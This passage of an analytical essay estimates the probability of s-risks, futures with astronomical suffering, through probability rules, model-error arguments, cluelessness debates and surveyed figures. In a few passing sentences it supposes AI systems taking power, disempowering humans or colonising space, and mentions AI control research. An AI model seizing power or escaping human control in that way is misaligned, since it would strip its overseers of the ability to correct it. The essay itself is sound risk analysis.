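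It is also hard to tell how evidence bears on unlisted s-risks. A worldwide ban on cruel simulations would make those simulations less likely, but its effect on unlisted scenarios would depend on what they were. The ban might be a sign that people had become more compassionate, which would help against many dangers, or it might push the same research into a form nobody had thought to ban.

Kyle Stanford, another philosopher of science, gave a historical reason to take the catch-all seriously. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) he argued that scientists have repeatedly accepted the best theory they could think of when no one had yet thought of a better one that their evidence supported equally well. He called this the problem of unconceived alternatives. His main examples come from nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's.

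A common reply to Stanford is that science now has far more researchers, who explore the alternatives more thoroughly. This reply is weak for s-risks because so few people study them. But Stanford's argument is about overlooked explanations of existing evidence, which can be true whatever people do, while an overlooked s-risk may never happen. The history he cites therefore supports leaving some probability for unlisted scenarios, but it doesn't show how much.

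### Revising probabilities after a discovery

In 2013 the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, which they called reverse Bayesianism, for how a reasonable person should respond when she becomes aware of a new possibility. She makes room for it by reducing the probabilities of all the old possibilities by the same proportion.

Suppose somebody gives a sadistic dictatorship 2%, cruel simulations 1%, and a future without astronomical suffering 97%, and treats the three as mutually exclusive. She then learns of another scenario that would cause astronomical suffering and gives it 3%. Under reverse Bayesianism she multiplies each old probability by 0.97, so the dictatorship falls to 1.94% and the simulations to 0.97%. The dictatorship is still twice as likely as the simulations, but her total for astronomical suffering has risen from 3% to 5.91%.

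The result is different if she had already reserved 5% for "something else", making her total 8%. If that reserve covered the new scenario, she can move 3 percentage points from it to the new entry. The total stays at 8%, and 2% remains for other unlisted scenarios.

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that the probability ratios between old possibilities should not always stay fixed, because becoming aware of something can change what the existing evidence suggests. For example, learning of a scenario in which technology makes any government impossible to overthrow would be a reason to worry more about dictators, but not about wild animals on other planets. The reserve might also need to change, since a surprising discovery could suggest that many more scenarios remain to be found, or few if the discovery completed an obvious pattern.

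None of these rules determines how large the reserve should be at the start, so someone who reserves 1% and someone who reserves 50% can both follow them perfectly. The rules relate a person's probabilities before a discovery to her probabilities afterwards. She has to supply the initial probabilities and the probability of the new scenario herself.

Consistency offers a partial test. A person who expects her estimate of the total probability to move in a particular direction should adjust it now. If every new scenario over the past ten years has raised that estimate, and she expects the next one to do the same, she has reserved too little probability for unlisted scenarios. If years of searching have turned up only variants of scenarios she already knew, her reserve may be too large. The test compares her reserve only with the scenarios people discover, so it cannot detect those that nobody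 is able to imagine.

### The chance that the analysis is wrong

An estimate can fail through bad reasoning as well as through missing entries. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability of disaster holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

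Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is. She should then put the probability of disaster at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, with almost all of it coming from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

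Serious mistakes in published research are common enough to matter. One analysis that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Another found errors in about 11% of a sample of statistical results from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most came from rounding and copying.

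Some historical estimates were wrong because they omitted a physical process, much as a list of scenarios can omit a scenario. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. They could have included that reaction. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old without allowing for heat from radioactive decay, which he could not have included because nobody had discovered it yet.

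Particle colliders provide a more direct test. Before the RHIC collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that the chance it would produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they reported. After RHIC had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found that the physicists had wrongly treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. Their corrected limit was lower, at one in a trillion per year, so the error had not concealed a larger danger.

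Physicists have quoted even smaller figures for the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster involving black holes. That is the risk if the physics and the calculation are right. The chance that they are wrong is far larger, because no human argument is that reliable.

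If an argument leads to an estimate of one in a billion, doubts about the argument should raise that estimate, because almost any other answer would be higher. For the same reason, doubt should lower an estimate of 99.9%. Doubt could lower a moderate estimate as easily as raise it, but it makes little difference there. Ord and colleagues give the example of a risk that changes from 10% to 10.001%.

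The paper also applies the argument to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% raises a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

The argument is a problem for sceptics who put the total probability of s-risks very low. Suppose a sceptic works through every scenario she knows and arrives at a total of one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that her analysis is badly wrong, and a 1% chance of astronomical suffering in that case, the total is about one in 10,000. To defend her original figure, she would have to explain why astronomical suffering would be extremely unlikely even if her analysis were badly wrong.

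But the 1% chance of astronomical suffering if she is wrong is a guess, as hard to justify as the unlisted remainder. If the right figure were one in a million, astronomical suffering would be very unlikely even if she were wrong. Ord and colleagues say people have very little idea what the equivalent number should be for the collider. Without a reason to set the figure for astronomical suffering high, the possibility of error cannot make such suffering likely.

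### Limits that do not depend on a list

Some evidence limits the total probability of all dangers of a certain kind, including those nobody has thought of. Humanity has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had a 0.15% chance of ending it in each century, it would have had only a 5% chance of lasting this long. The calculation covers asteroids, volcanoes and any natural danger still unknown, although Tegmark and Bostrom's point about survivors weakens it. Baumann similarly argues that the absence of any sign of alien life makes natural suffering on many planets less likely, whatever kinds of creatures might be suffering.

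Technologies that don't exist yet have no track record, but a shared prerequisite can still limit the probability of their risks. In an earlier example, there was a 12% chance that civilisation would spread through space and that nobody in power would try to prevent large-scale suffering. If every s-risk needs both conditions, the chance that at least one unlisted scenario happens is also no more than 12%.

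This limit holds only if the conditions are necessary. Some unlisted s-risk might not need space settlement, or might happen despite the best efforts of everyone in power. If there is a 10% chance that the conditions are not necessary, and the probability of astronomical suffering could be as high as 100% in that case, the limit rises to 0.9 × 12% + 10%, or 20.8%. To lower it, a sceptic would have to find reasons why s-risks without those conditions are unlikely, which is easier than listing all of those risks.

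## Whether unforeseen developments would cause astronomical suffering

The probability of astronomical suffering from unlisted scenarios is the probability of a major unforeseen development multiplied by the share of such developments that lead to astronomical suffering. Nuclear weapons, for example, were a major development that nobody in 1800 foresaw. If the probability of such a development is 90% and the share that lead to astronomical suffering is 1%, the result is 0.9%. If the share is 20%, the result is 18%.

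Most of the uncertainty is about what share of major unforeseen developments would cause astronomical suffering. That share could be one in ten or one in ten thousand, and there is no agreed way to choose between them. By contrast, an estimate above 50% for the chance that such a development happens at all can be too low by at most a factor of two, because no probability exceeds 100%.

The future will probably bring many unforeseen developments. If there were ten and each had a 1% chance of leading to astronomical suffering, the chance that at least one did would be up to 10%. The share of major developments that would lead to astronomical suffering depends on what counts as major. Someone who counted every new device would find thousands of developments, nearly all harmless, so an estimate of that share means little without the number of developments it covers.

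### What ignorance about the future supports

*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a philosophy paper on judging the value of the distant future, gathers evidence that long-range forecasts fail. Breaks in trends make it extremely hard to forecast even 30 years ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance within five years. The paper also cites the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that the course of history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict because anyone who could would already have the knowledge.

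This is good evidence for the first factor. A civilisation that lasts for thousands of years will almost certainly make discoveries that nobody today could describe. But this is hardly evidence about what share of those discoveries would cause suffering, because nobody can examine them in advance.

The principle of indifference is the rule that possibilities deserve equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. If we use it to estimate the share of unforeseen developments that would lead to astronomical suffering, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities, not on anything we know about them. With two possibilities, that a development leads to astronomical suffering or that it doesn't, the share is 50%. With three (great benefit, little difference and astronomical suffering), it is 33%, and with ten it is 10%.

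### The case for a small share

In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel considers the main argument for thinking that only a small share of unforeseen developments would cause astronomical suffering. A universe full of suffering is a fairly specific outcome, so it might seem extremely unlikely unless somebody deliberately aimed for it, and hardly anyone would. Many people would work hard to bring about a wonderful future, whereas a very bad one usually requires something to go wrong in a particular way. Most failed plans leave behind broken machines or empty planets rather than vast numbers of suffering minds.

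An unforeseen development would cause astronomical suffering only if it involved minds that can suffer, there were enormous numbers of them, it made enough of their experience bad, and nobody could stop it in time. If a third of unforeseen developments met the first condition, and a third of those left met each later one, about 1.2% would meet all four.

The specificity argument is weaker for a very large civilisation. Suppose a future contained a million times as much conscious experience as Earth's whole history. Even if suffering's share of that experience were one ten-thousandth of its share on Earth, there would be a hundred times as much suffering as in all of Earth's history. Such a future could be overwhelmingly happy, and nothing very specific would have to go wrong. The argument loses little of its strength when applied to futures worse than extinction, because in those the suffering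 has to outweigh everything good.

### Suffering as a by-product

Daniel agrees that people are very unlikely to build an AI whose final goal is to create suffering, but he thinks evil intent accounts for only a tiny part of the danger. The first artificial minds might be unable to use language, so their makers could cause huge numbers of them to suffer without noticing. An AI built to make paperclips might create worker programs that learn through pain, as people learn not to touch a hot plate. Competition can also lead rivals to cause suffering that all of them would rather avoid.

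An efficient agent would cause suffering only if the best available way to do something involved suffering or produced it as a side effect. Althaus and Gloor think one useful option that involves suffering would be enough, because they expect a powerful agent without compassion to accept suffering for "even the slightest benefit". But an efficient agent compares each option with the alternatives. If a machine that feels nothing could do the same work with less energy, the agent would build that machine.

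If an agent had twenty large tasks, and each had an independent 10% chance that the best method involved suffering, the chance that at least one did would be 88%. But the tasks are probably not independent. Whether pain is an efficient way to guide a capable mind may have the same answer for all twenty. If there is a 10% chance that pain is efficient, the chance that at least one task involves suffering is also about 10%. New inventions could raise this chance or lower it, for instance by making a painless method more efficient.

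Tomasik has a simpler reason to expect harm from surprises. He expects that if somebody discovered an enormous new supply of computing power, most people would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. There is a lot of room for such growth, since Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. If a civilisation used the rest to run minds, total suffering would rise unless suffering was exceedingly rare among them.

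This argument doesn't depend on malice or any particular technology, but it applies only to developments that greatly increase the number of minds. A new theory of gravity, for example, might never do that. If one in five major developments did, and one in twenty of those led to astronomical suffering, then 1% of major developments would lead to it.

### Testing the precedents for scale

No past development could have caused astronomical suffering, because people have never had the means to settle other planets or create minds in enormous numbers. The lack of past cases is therefore not evidence that only a small share of unforeseen developments would cause it. Past developments can show only how suffering arises and whether people stop it.

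Factory farming is the usual precedent. Althaus and Gloor write that technology's record on the suffering humans inflict on other animals is negative. Daniel describes s-risks as roughly as severe as factory farming for each victim but larger in scope, and they would have to be much larger. Suppose, generously, that farmed animals suffer a hundred times as much each year as all wild animals together. A century of factory farming would then equal 10,000 years of suffering in the wild. Animals have lived on Earth for at least 500 million years, so farming would have added about 0.002% to the total.

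Factory farming is therefore a precedent for how astronomical suffering could arise, as a by-product of economic motives, but not for its scale. It also shows that a practice can continue for decades after people learn of the suffering it causes. Daniel also mentions wars, which fall even further short of astronomical suffering because they mostly harm one species and usually end within years.

Both examples also come from people looking for harm. Vaccines and anaesthetics were major developments too, and they prevented a great deal of suffering. Estimating what share of major developments are harmful requires counting the good and neutral ones as well as a few bad cases.

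Wild-animal suffering is the largest known amount of suffering. It isn't astronomical in the sense used here, because it makes up nearly all of the total that an s-risk would have to exceed. A thousand times as much suffering would require life like Earth's on a thousand planets for 500 million years, or on half a million planets for a million years. A civilisation that spread through the galaxy could cause this just by copying Earth's ecosystems onto other planets, whereas factory farming would have to grow by a factor of many millions to cause as much suffering.

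Althaus and Gloor grant that evolution gives their view only weak support, partly because it is a single case and people could not have observed a case that produced no minds. The processes that form stars and mountains are indifferent to suffering, as evolution is, but as far as anyone knows they have never hurt anything. Evolution produced suffering because it built creatures that had to steer themselves away from danger. The precedent is relevant to developments that create minds of that kind, and much less relevant to others.

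### The symmetry objection

Unforeseen developments could also bring vast happiness. Althaus and Gloor concede that many of the sources of suffering they list could produce pleasure instead. If some useful algorithms turned out to suffer, others might turn out to be happy. *Axiological Cluelessness* takes this idea furthest by considering somebody who knows nothing about the distant future. That person would have no reason to think its good more likely to outweigh its bad than the reverse, so the probability distribution of its net value would be symmetric around zero, with an expected value of zero.

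This symmetry concerns the balance of good and bad. It doesn't determine how likely astronomical suffering is, as three imaginary futures show:

| What could happen | Expected net value | Chance of astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|
| 1% vast happiness, 1% equally vast suffering, 98% neither | 0 | 1% |
| 50% vast happiness, 50% equally vast suffering | 0 | 50% |
| Vast happiness and equally vast suffering together, for certain | 0 | 100% |

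The last row is possible because one future can contain both. Daniel gives the example of a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Most people might be glad that such a universe existed, but it would still contain astronomical suffering.

Vast happiness and vast suffering may even tend to occur together. A cheap way to run minds would make both easier to produce, so its discovery could raise the chance of an s-risk as well as the chance of an enormous happy population. The objection matters to anyone deciding whether a large future is worth having, but it is no reason to think that unforeseen developments seldom cause astronomical suffering.

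### Fragile value

Althaus and Gloor answer the symmetry objection by arguing that human values are complex and fragile. The things people would value highly on reflection are a small fraction of what is possible, while strong suffering can take many forms. A process aimed at neither would then be more likely to create something terrible by accident than something wonderful. Their example is a Boltzmann brain, a mind that forms for a moment when particles happen to come together in the right way. Many people would care little whether such a mind felt a few seconds of intense happiness, because the experience would not be part of an actual life, but they might still be troubled if it were in agony.

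The example shows that people may value happiness and suffering differently, not that accidental agony is more common than accidental joy. Someone who gives a moment of simple pleasure as much weight as a moment of equally intense pain has no reason to accept the asymmetry. Counting possible arrangements of matter doesn't help much either, because most of them contain no minds and agents don't choose among them at random.

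In the same article, Althaus and Gloor compare creating vast happiness without also causing vast suffering to hitting a bull's-eye, because it takes a great deal of control. It is therefore only partly reassuring that people seek good outcomes. They could get most of what they wanted, and the outcome could still contain many times Earth's total suffering.

Some prominent effective altruists privately told Althaus and Gloor that they expected the future to contain a million times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor agree that happiness will probably exceed suffering in expectation, perhaps by quite a bit, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. But they think justifying a ratio of a million to one would require enormous evidence, and that unknown possibilities should move the estimate closer to equal amounts of each.

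A small doubt about a model can greatly lower the expected ratio of happiness to suffering. Suppose a forecaster is 99% sure of a model that predicts a million times as much happiness as suffering, and gives the other 1% to a future of the same size with equal amounts of each. Her expected happiness is then only about 199 times her expected suffering. To keep that ratio above 500,000 to 1, her doubt would have to stay below about two in a million.

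Neither ratio gives the chance of astronomical suffering. In the forecaster's case, nearly all the expected suffering comes from the 1% chance that her model is wrong. A future with a million-to-one ratio could still be an s-risk if it were big enough, since a millionth of an immense amount can be more than all the suffering there has ever been on Earth.

### Whether people would stop in time

An unforeseen development causes astronomical suffering only if nobody discovers its effects and prevents the suffering. Tomasik discusses a similar argument for keeping humanity going, based on "option value", the benefit of being able to decide later. Its supporters say that people know very little now but, if they survive, could learn whether spreading through space would be good or bad. They could then stop if it would be bad, or go ahead if it would be good, perhaps reducing suffering in ways nobody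 has yet imagined.

Tomasik answers that this assumes future people will do the right thing. He expects them to do the wrong thing much of the time, judging by the cases he can imagine, such as the sudden supply of computing power. He thinks the human impulse to promote life puts concern for suffering at a disadvantage. Even so, he finds it plausible that waiting and learning would bring gains large enough for the winners to compensate the losers, and he suggests concessions to people who want to reduce suffering.

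The share of major developments that would cause astronomical suffering depends heavily on the chance that people would correct them. If 10% would cause it when left alone, and people stopped four out of five of those, the share would be 2%. To stop one, people have to notice the suffering, care about it and still have the power to act. They might not notice suffering in minds without language, and factory farming shows how they can notice suffering without caring enough to stop it. They would no longer have the power to act if they discovered the suffering after colonies had spread beyond anyone's control, or if the development put an indifferent agent in charge. The chance of correction is therefore a good reason to lower the estimated share for slow and visible harms, but a poor one for harms that are hidden or irreversible.

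### Unawareness

All these arguments assume that people can at least roughly weigh the unknown. DiGiovanni (2025) doubts this in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*. He uses "unawareness" to mean that people have only a coarse idea of many possible outcomes and no idea of others. Their knowledge places very few constraints on what they don't know.

He gives the example of somebody who campaigns for the welfare of digital minds and then realises that public sympathy for AIs could help dangerous ones take power. To decide whether this should also make her more pessimistic about the effects she hasn't thought of, and by how much, she would have to know how likely she was to discover this possibility and miss others. The possibilities people notice are a biased sample, because they depend on personal interests, chance conversations and what a small community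 already believes. Lists of s-risks are an extreme case, because people compile them by looking for astronomical suffering. Every development on the lists leads to it, so nobody can use them to estimate what share of all developments do.

DiGiovanni therefore represents beliefs with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Under his rule, known as maximality, one action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. He applies this to research on controlling AI systems. The research might lower the chance that human-disempowering AIs colonise space by as much as two percentage points, or raise it by as much as one, since it could make companies complacent. He admits that he made these figures up, and says that this is his point. He concludes that concern for everyone's welfare gives no reason to prefer one strategy to another.

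This would also undermine the claim that unknown benefits and harms cancel out. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) replies that not knowing whether the unknown consequences are net good or net bad is different from knowing that they balance exactly. Even if they seemed to balance today, the next discovery would change that.

His conclusion is about comparing actions, not about whether an outcome will occur. Unlike a probability, an action's effect can be negative as well as positive, so a wide range of estimates often includes both and leaves the choice open. If the share could be anything from 0.01% to 20%, and a major surprise has a 90% chance, the unlisted remainder lies between 0.009% and 18%. That range is too wide to support the claim that astronomical suffering is likely, but it excludes a remainder as low as one in a million. Unawareness still weakens the estimate, because it makes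 both ends of the range hard to defend.

The best reply is Vinding's (2026) *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which accepts much of the uncertainty but rejects the all-or-nothing rule. In one example, a group of beings faces a lifetime of torture. Doing nothing will certainly help none of them. The expected effect of acting ranges from preventing all the torture to adding a nanosecond of it. Under maximality the choice is undecided, because one end of the range is very slightly negative. If a trivial piece of evidence moved that end just above zero, acting would suddenly become strictly better. Vinding argues that an option can instead be better supported to a degree, for instance according to the midpoint of its range.

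DiGiovanni replied below the essay that the ends of the range may themselves be hopelessly vague, which would make the degrees vague too. Another judge of the competition Vinding had entered objected that when options are compared by their midpoints, adding the same background consequences to both can reverse the verdict. Vinding's torture case is still a strong objection to maximality as the only standard. It shows that people's other knowledge can still count when distributions disagree, though it doesn't supply the missing knowledge about unforeseen developments.

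Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, prefers to use single probabilities but treat them as fragile, meaning that further investigation could change them a lot. Somebody might put the share at 1% and expect a year's work to move it to 0.1% or 10%. Lewis considers many questions about the deep future extremely hard but "not totally intractable", and he thinks it is a grave mistake to settle them with naive guesses while working hard on easier, less important ones. Some questions that bear on the share can be studied, including whether capable minds need something like pain in order to learn, and how often societies have given up a profitable practice once they knew what it did to its victims.

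## Estimates of the total chance of astronomical suffering

Few people have published a figure for the total probability of astronomical suffering, and most of them compare it with the probability of human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a single probability of extinction can be informative when its time horizon, assumptions, evidence and definition of the outcome are clear, but that its precision can mislead when they are not. Estimates for astronomical suffering seldom make any of these clear.

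### Published figures

The most definite number is a lower limit. *Review of the book* (Rozas, 2023), which discusses Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, reports that Baumann puts the probability of s-risks at 0.1% or higher. The figure covers the future as a whole and uses the absolute definition. As a lower limit, it is consistent with a best guess of 0.2% or 20%. Rozas describes no calculation behind it. *S-risk FAQ* (Baumann, 2017) argued that anyone who dismisses s-risks must be highly confident that their probability is negligible. To reject Baumann's lower limit, a sceptic would have to be more than 99.9% sure that no s-risk will happen.

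In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel argues that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI, because both involve the same technologies. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who worries about extinction but not about s-risks. But sharing a technology doesn't make two outcomes similarly likely once the technology exists. Aird's (2020) database of existential risk estimates records that Ord based his 10% estimate for AI on a 50% chance of AI more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that humanity then loses control of its future. If such an AI had a 0.2% chance of causing astronomical suffering, s-risks from AI would be a hundred times less likely than the catastrophe Ord describes.

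Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed similarly in an online discussion that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than existential catastrophes. Another participant had suggested that an s-risk could be a million times worse without being a million times less likely. Christiano had a strict definition in mind, since he doubted that most of the scenarios under discussion would lead to deliberately maximised suffering, with conflict as the main exception.

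Aird also lists a 2019 estimate by Christiano that failure to align AI with human intentions lowers the expected value of the future by about 10%. A hundredth of this is 0.1%, the same as Baumann's lower limit. The match is weak evidence because the 10% measures lost value rather than the probability of extinction, and because Christiano called it "kind of a random number".

A later forum contributor made what they called a wild guess that an s-risk is a tenth as likely as several rival AI systems becoming powerful at about the same time. Someone who gave that rivalry a 50% chance would put the chance of an s-risk at 5%.

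According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide, the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. This concession carries some weight because the Center exists to reduce s-risks. 80,000 Hours also guesses that outcomes worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction itself.

### Starting from an estimate of extinction

Ratios like Daniel's and Christiano's give a probability only when combined with an estimate of the chance of extinction, and those estimates vary widely. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for AI causing extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. Attendees at a later Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% before it began, probably partly because they had chosen to attend. An updated version of *The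 Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that, as of March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, including about 3 percentage points from AI.

| Estimate for AI-related extinction or disempowerment | S-risks ten times less likely | S-risks a hundred times less likely |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (Metaculus) | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 5% (AI researchers, median) | 0.5% | 0.05% |
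| 16.2% (AI researchers, mean) | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 50.5% (Harvard audience, mean) | 5.1% | 0.51% |

Daniel's "not much" presumably means a factor of ten at most, so the middle column is roughly the least he could have meant. The choice of starting estimate changes the result about 17-fold, more than the choice between the two ratios does.

An estimate for extinction also puts no upper limit on s-risks, because either can occur without the other. In the examples from Baumann's FAQ, an empty universe would be an existential catastrophe without astronomical suffering, a thriving civilisation that ran on suffering algorithms would be an s-risk without an existential catastrophe, and uncontrolled AI could be both. Someone could therefore give extinction a 1% chance and astronomical suffering a 40% chance without contradiction.

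### Tomasik's 70%

Tomasik gives the highest number in this literature, a probability of about 70% that if humans or their descendants colonise space, this will cause more suffering than it reduces. He gives the opposite result about 30%. These figures are not estimates of the total chance of astronomical suffering. They consider only suffering, not happiness, and leave aside any compromise between people who want to settle space and people who want to prevent suffering.

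The estimate assumes that colonisation happens, and it is about whether total suffering would increase, not by how much. A slight increase would count towards the 70% without being an s-risk. An s-risk could also fall within the 30%. If settlers relieved a thousand times Earth's past suffering among animals on other planets, but caused a hundred times Earth's past suffering themselves, they would reduce total suffering and still cause an astronomical amount of it.

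Converting the 70% into a probability of an s-risk requires two more estimates, the chance of colonisation and the share of harmful cases that are large enough to count as an s-risk. If each were 50%, these cases would contribute 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 17.5%. Tomasik would probably choose a high share, since he expects settlers to use far more of each star's energy than planets with animals do.

### What surveys ask

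No survey or forecasting question from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked for the probability of outcomes worse than extinction. Aird's database, last updated in May 2020, has headings for AI, pandemics, nanotechnology, nuclear war, climate change and natural risks, but none for suffering.

Surveys of AI researchers have come close to estimating the chance of astronomical suffering, but they group it with extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts estimated how severe various harms would be over five years, which is too short for any of the usual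 s-risk scenarios.

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the most useful recent survey, asked 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. Their median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle, a 65% chance that someone creates one by 2100 and a 20% chance that someone does by 2030. They thought that within a decade of the first digital mind, these minds together might have as much capacity for welfare as billions of humans. That is comparable to the present human population, so even if all of them suffered, the total would be far from astronomical unless their numbers grew enormously.

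The experts disagreed about whether digital minds would have more good in their lives than bad. Even if they had agreed, their answer would not have given the probability of an s-risk, because a population can be happy on balance and still contain vast suffering. The survey's organisers also warn that it may have attracted people who find digital minds especially likely or important.

### An estimate from three inputs

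With so few published figures, anyone who wants a total has to build one. A simple formula brings together the parts of the argument:

total = c × [1 − (1 − L) × (1 − U)]

Here c is the probability that the shared prerequisites hold. These are mainly the technology to settle space or create artificial minds, and powerful agents who don't care enough about suffering to prevent it. L is the probability that at least one listed scenario occurs if the prerequisites hold, and U is the same probability for unlisted scenarios. The three sets of inputs below are illustrations, not forecasts.

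| Illustration | c | L | U | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.08% |
| Middle | 50% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| High | 80% | 10% | 30% | 30% |

In the middle illustration, the part in square brackets is 1 − 0.98 × 0.96 = 5.92%, the chance that at least one scenario occurs if the prerequisites hold. The prerequisites have a 50% chance of holding, so the total chance is 2.96%.

L would be 2% if five independent scenarios each had a 0.4% chance once the prerequisites hold. U would be 4% if there were an 80% chance of a major unforeseen development and a 5% chance that it leads to astronomical suffering. The U of 30% in the high illustration could come from a 90% chance of such a development and a one-in-three chance that it leads to astronomical suffering. That is a very pessimistic view of unforeseen developments, and nobody has offered evidence for it.

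L and U both have to be conditional on the prerequisites holding. If a forecaster's estimates of them already allow for the chance that civilisation never leaves Earth, multiplying by c counts that chance twice and makes the total too low.

The formula also treats listed and unlisted scenarios as independent once the prerequisites hold, but this has little effect on the totals. By the Fréchet bounds, the middle total is between 2% and 3%, and the high total between 24% and 32%, however the two kinds of scenario depend on each other.

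Leaving out scenarios that don't need the prerequisites can matter more, at least for low estimates. If natural suffering on distant planets and similar cases had a separate probability of 0.1%, the low total would more than double, from 0.08% to 0.18%, while the middle total would rise only from 2.96% to 3.06%.

### Which input matters most

The high total is 370 times the low one. To see where the difference comes from, start with the middle illustration and replace one input at a time with its low or high value:

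| Input changed | Total with its low value | Total with its high value |
|---|---|---|
| c (20% or 80%) | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| L (0.2% or 10%) | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| U (0.2% or 30%) | 1.1% | 15.7% |

The unlisted scenarios affect the total most because their probability has by far the widest range. Without them, the total in the high illustration would be 8% instead of 30%. Nearly three-quarters of the 30% therefore depends on the input with the least evidence.

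Changing c affects the total more than changing U or L by the same proportion. Doubling c doubles the total, from 3.0% to 5.9%, whereas doubling U raises it to 4.9% and doubling L raises it to 3.9%. But c can't exceed 100%, so in the middle illustration no discovery about the prerequisites could raise the total above 5.9%. Evidence that they are unlikely could lower it almost to zero.

In *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, forecasters tried to list every plausible catastrophe, and overlooked ones still received one of the highest probabilities. This supports giving unlisted scenarios a higher probability than most single listed ones, but doesn't necessarily support making U larger than L, the total for all the listed ones.

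Someone who can't choose between the three illustrations can average their totals, weighting each by how plausible she finds it. With weights of 60% for the low one, 35% for the middle one and 5% for the high one, the average is 2.6%. More than half of that average comes from the high illustration, even though she thinks it is probably wrong.

The total also depends on the kind of average used. The same forecasters gave a third world war probabilities of 10%, 10%, 12% and 40%, and combined these into 15% with a geometric mean, which reduces the influence of the highest figure. An ordinary average would have been 18%. The gap is much wider for the three s-risk totals with equal weights, where the geometric mean is 1.9% and the ordinary average is 10.9%. When one person is unsure which set of inputs is right, the ordinary average is correct because it follows from the rules of probability.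 When several people disagree, the choice of average is open to dispute.

### How the definition changes the total

On the absolute definition, even the middle illustration could be much too low. If a very large civilisation without common government would almost certainly fill some of its colonies with wildlife, as the commenter on the galaxy's ten billion star systems argued, L could be 80% or more. Stricter definitions have the opposite effect. The table keeps c at 50%:

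| What counts | L | U | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far more suffering than Earth's past total, if large civilisations usually cause it | 80% | 4% | 40% |
| The same amount, if they seldom cause it | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| Suffering that outweighs everything good in the future | 0.5% | 1% | 0.7% |
| Suffering that somebody maximises on purpose | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.03% |

The last two rows apply if one in four and one in a hundred, respectively, of the cases in the second row meet the stricter definition. These estimates may still be too high, because deliberate cruelty needs a motive as well as indifference, and that extra requirement would lower c.

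Much of the apparent disagreement could therefore come from different definitions. Christiano's hundredfold ratio applies to something close to the last row, while Baumann's lower limit applies to the first two rows. They could agree about every scenario and still give totals that differ by a factor of a thousand.

Raising the required amount of suffering may lower the total chance less than requiring the suffering to outweigh the good would. If the possible amounts are spread widely enough, a tenfold higher threshold excludes few cases. Suppose an s-risk needs at least ten times Earth's past suffering, and the amount is equally likely to fall in each of ten bands, starting with 10 to 100 times and 100 to 1,000 times. Raising the threshold to 100 times would then lower a 3% total to 2.7%, and raising it to a million times would lower it to 1.5%.

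Rozas thinks the absolute definition is too strict because it excludes factory farming, so he prefers to count any future with "substantial amounts of suffering". On that wording the probability would be close to 100%, since factory farming already exists. He also thinks the absolute definition is too broad, for the same reason as in the headache-prone galaxy example. He considers replacing total suffering with average well-being or with the number of lives that contain more bad than good. The 10^25 unhappy beings among 10^35 happy ones would hardly affect the average, but they would still be included in the number of bad lives. Rozas notes that each alternative also has unwelcome implications.

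A strict definition can lower the total chance of astronomical suffering without proportionally lowering the amount of expected suffering it covers. *Is most expected suffering due to worst case scenarios* (2021) suggests possible tests for whether expected suffering is concentrated in the worst futures, such as whether the worst 1% of outcomes account for more than half of it. The essay acknowledges that the cut-offs are arbitrary. But if the worst 1% did account for more than half, a definition that covered only those outcomes would give a total chance of 1% and still include most of the expected suffering.

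### Building up a total and judging it directly

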